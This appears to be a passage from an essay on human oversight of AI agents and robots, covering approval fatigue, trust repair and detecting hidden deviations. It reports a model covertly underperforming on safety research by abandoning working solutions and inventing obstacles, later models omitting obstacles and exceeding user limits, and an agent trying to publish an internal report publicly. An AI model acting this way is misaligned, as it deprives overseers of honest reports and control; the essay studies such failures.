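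In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupted their agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% said they interrupted because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. These developers more often judged a surprise by whether it matched what they wanted than by whether it was dangerous.

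Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave an agent, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2.1%. A manual with ratings for each task, like the one Search proposes, would therefore have to overcome strong personal habits. But these developers were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and military operators might follow a manual more closely.

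### Does asking for approval catch the faults?

Asking a person to approve each action should catch faults before they do harm, but many people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

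The company ran an experiment that provides better evidence. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

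Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have made almost no difference, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the check missed. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and the announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same test. That number matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones without helping operators tell a justified surprise from a fault.

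Knowing about the risks may not make people more careful. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the finished code were also about as likely as others to approve the agent's actions without looking closely.

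People scrutinise whole plans more closely than individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, but they seem to have read them.

The earlier case for having the robot scout ask before it leaves the route assumed that the soldier's answer was usually right. But if the robot asks about every fallen branch, the soldier may be saying yes automatically by the time it asks about the minefield. It would be better for the soldier to review the whole route before setting out, and for the robot to ask only about changes that add danger.

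An incident that Anthropic describes shows that a surprising action can be neither a fault nor justified. Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Nothing had malfunctioned, and publishing would have put the report online, but the company did not want outsiders to read it. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. An operator who looked only for signs of a malfunction might have missed the problem.

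### Regaining trust after an unauthorised act

If a machine oversteps its authority, an obvious remedy is to have it promise to do better and accept tighter control. *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis (Kroon, 2025), tested this with 30 participants from the author's social network. Each participant led two robots in a simulated search for injured people. HelperBot followed the participant's orders, while RescueBot explored by itself but had to ask before using HelperBot.

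About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to help it clear an obstacle or rescue someone, without asking the participant. This served the mission, but RescueBot could easily have asked. It then promised to do better. With half the participants, it also started recommending actions instead of announcing them, and gave them a button that stopped it from calling on HelperBot.

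| Average trust score | Before the act | Just after it | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust did not recover in either group. After the promise, it fell by 4.5 points more in the group whose robot also gave up authority, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published figures, the margin of error for that difference is about 8.5 points, so reducing the robot's authority could have raised trust a little or lowered it considerably.

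Every participant saw the unauthorised act and heard a promise, so the experiment can't show whether the promise helped or how much the act damaged trust. The simulation also slowed down badly during the mission, and several participants complained about slow robots. That could have lowered trust in both groups.

Kroon suggests the button may have reminded people of the act. It also gave them another decision to make when they were already busy. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it, but five of those nine later lifted the restriction and left it off. Some participants felt betrayed by RescueBot, while others liked its assertiveness. One wrote that people don't need full control as long as the robots keep them informed, and another thought the robots had only ever followed orders.

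Research on other ways to repair trust is also inconclusive. According to *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, apologies tend to work better soon after the event, explanations work less well after a severe violation, and no method has proved best overall.

Trust is probably harder to repair after an unethical act than after a merely unapproved one, because an unethical act reveals something about the machine's principles that a promise can't easily outweigh. It can also reduce trust in other machines, as Manoli and colleagues found, and an apology from one AI gives people little reason to trust another.

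### Enough trust for the next task

*Active Trust Management* proposes *trust satisficing*, a less ambitious aim than restoring trust, in which the team seeks only enough trust for its next task. If there is too little, the robot can try to raise it, or people can reduce how much they need by taking more control. If the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the team should deliberately reduce trust, for example by warning people about the robot's limits. A slow rover mapping an empty building might run by itself, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close supervision.

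By this standard, the trust scores may understate how useful Kroon's button was. A leader who can stop RescueBot from taking HelperBot doesn't need to trust RescueBot as much with that decision. Whether the team rescued people safely under the new arrangement would be a fairer test than whether its leader felt better about RescueBot.

A task may require more trust than the robot's reliability justifies. A robot that raised a soldier's trust to the level the mission needed could cause overtrust, and one that failed to detect its own limits would not warn anyone about them. Taking back control also takes attention, which Search wants the Air Force to measure. A pilot with time for one command every five minutes can't suddenly start flying a second aircraft. *Active Trust Management* therefore recommends deciding before a mission who will take control and when.

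Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework as a whole. It draws on an experiment in which 22 people each searched a room with two robots that stopped responding for a time. One participant doubted that trust could recover, saying, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in trust were related to how closely people moved in step with the robot they used most, so a robot might be able to detect falling trust from movement.

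### When the machine hides the deviation

An operator can question, correct or forgive a deviation only after finding out about it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes a November 2026 report by OpenAI, which found that its model underperformed on some safety research without telling the people who had assigned it. The model sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to flag this. The company found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. One of its researchers suggested that the model had doubts about the tasks but did not want to refuse them openly.

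An open refusal could have been legitimate. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI accepts that a model may refuse a task on safety grounds but says the model should tell the user what it won't do.

Suppose the soldier orders the robot scout onto the short track and the robot judges it too dangerous. If the robot refuses and gives its reason, the soldier can argue, overrule it or choose another route, and learns something about the robot's priorities. If it falsely reports a fallen tree across the track, the soldier still gets a safe route but has a wrong map, and may send that map to another patrol that urgently needs the track.

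False reports would also corrupt the statistics that Search recommends operators use. Engineers would record the imaginary tree as difficult terrain or a failure of the robot's camera, and might spend months improving the wrong part.

Initiative and honest reporting don't necessarily improve together. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a later model that had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable when explaining what it had done. It could carry on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it. OpenAI did release the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but its own assessment, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave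 known obstacles out of their reports.

Operators therefore need evidence beyond the machine's own account. Few software developers seem to collect it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. In more than half of the answers about what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, developers wanted agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo.

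For the scout, such evidence could come from a sensor log that the robot can't edit, or from occasionally sending someone to look at a track it has reported as blocked. Suppose one in 20 of its reports of a blocked track is false. A soldier who checked ten of them would have only a 40% chance of finding a false one:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An army that pooled 100 such checks from robots running the same software would have a 99% chance of detecting a hidden deviation. The soldier behind the robot may therefore find such deviations almost impossible to notice, but an organisation that compares many missions may find them much more easily.
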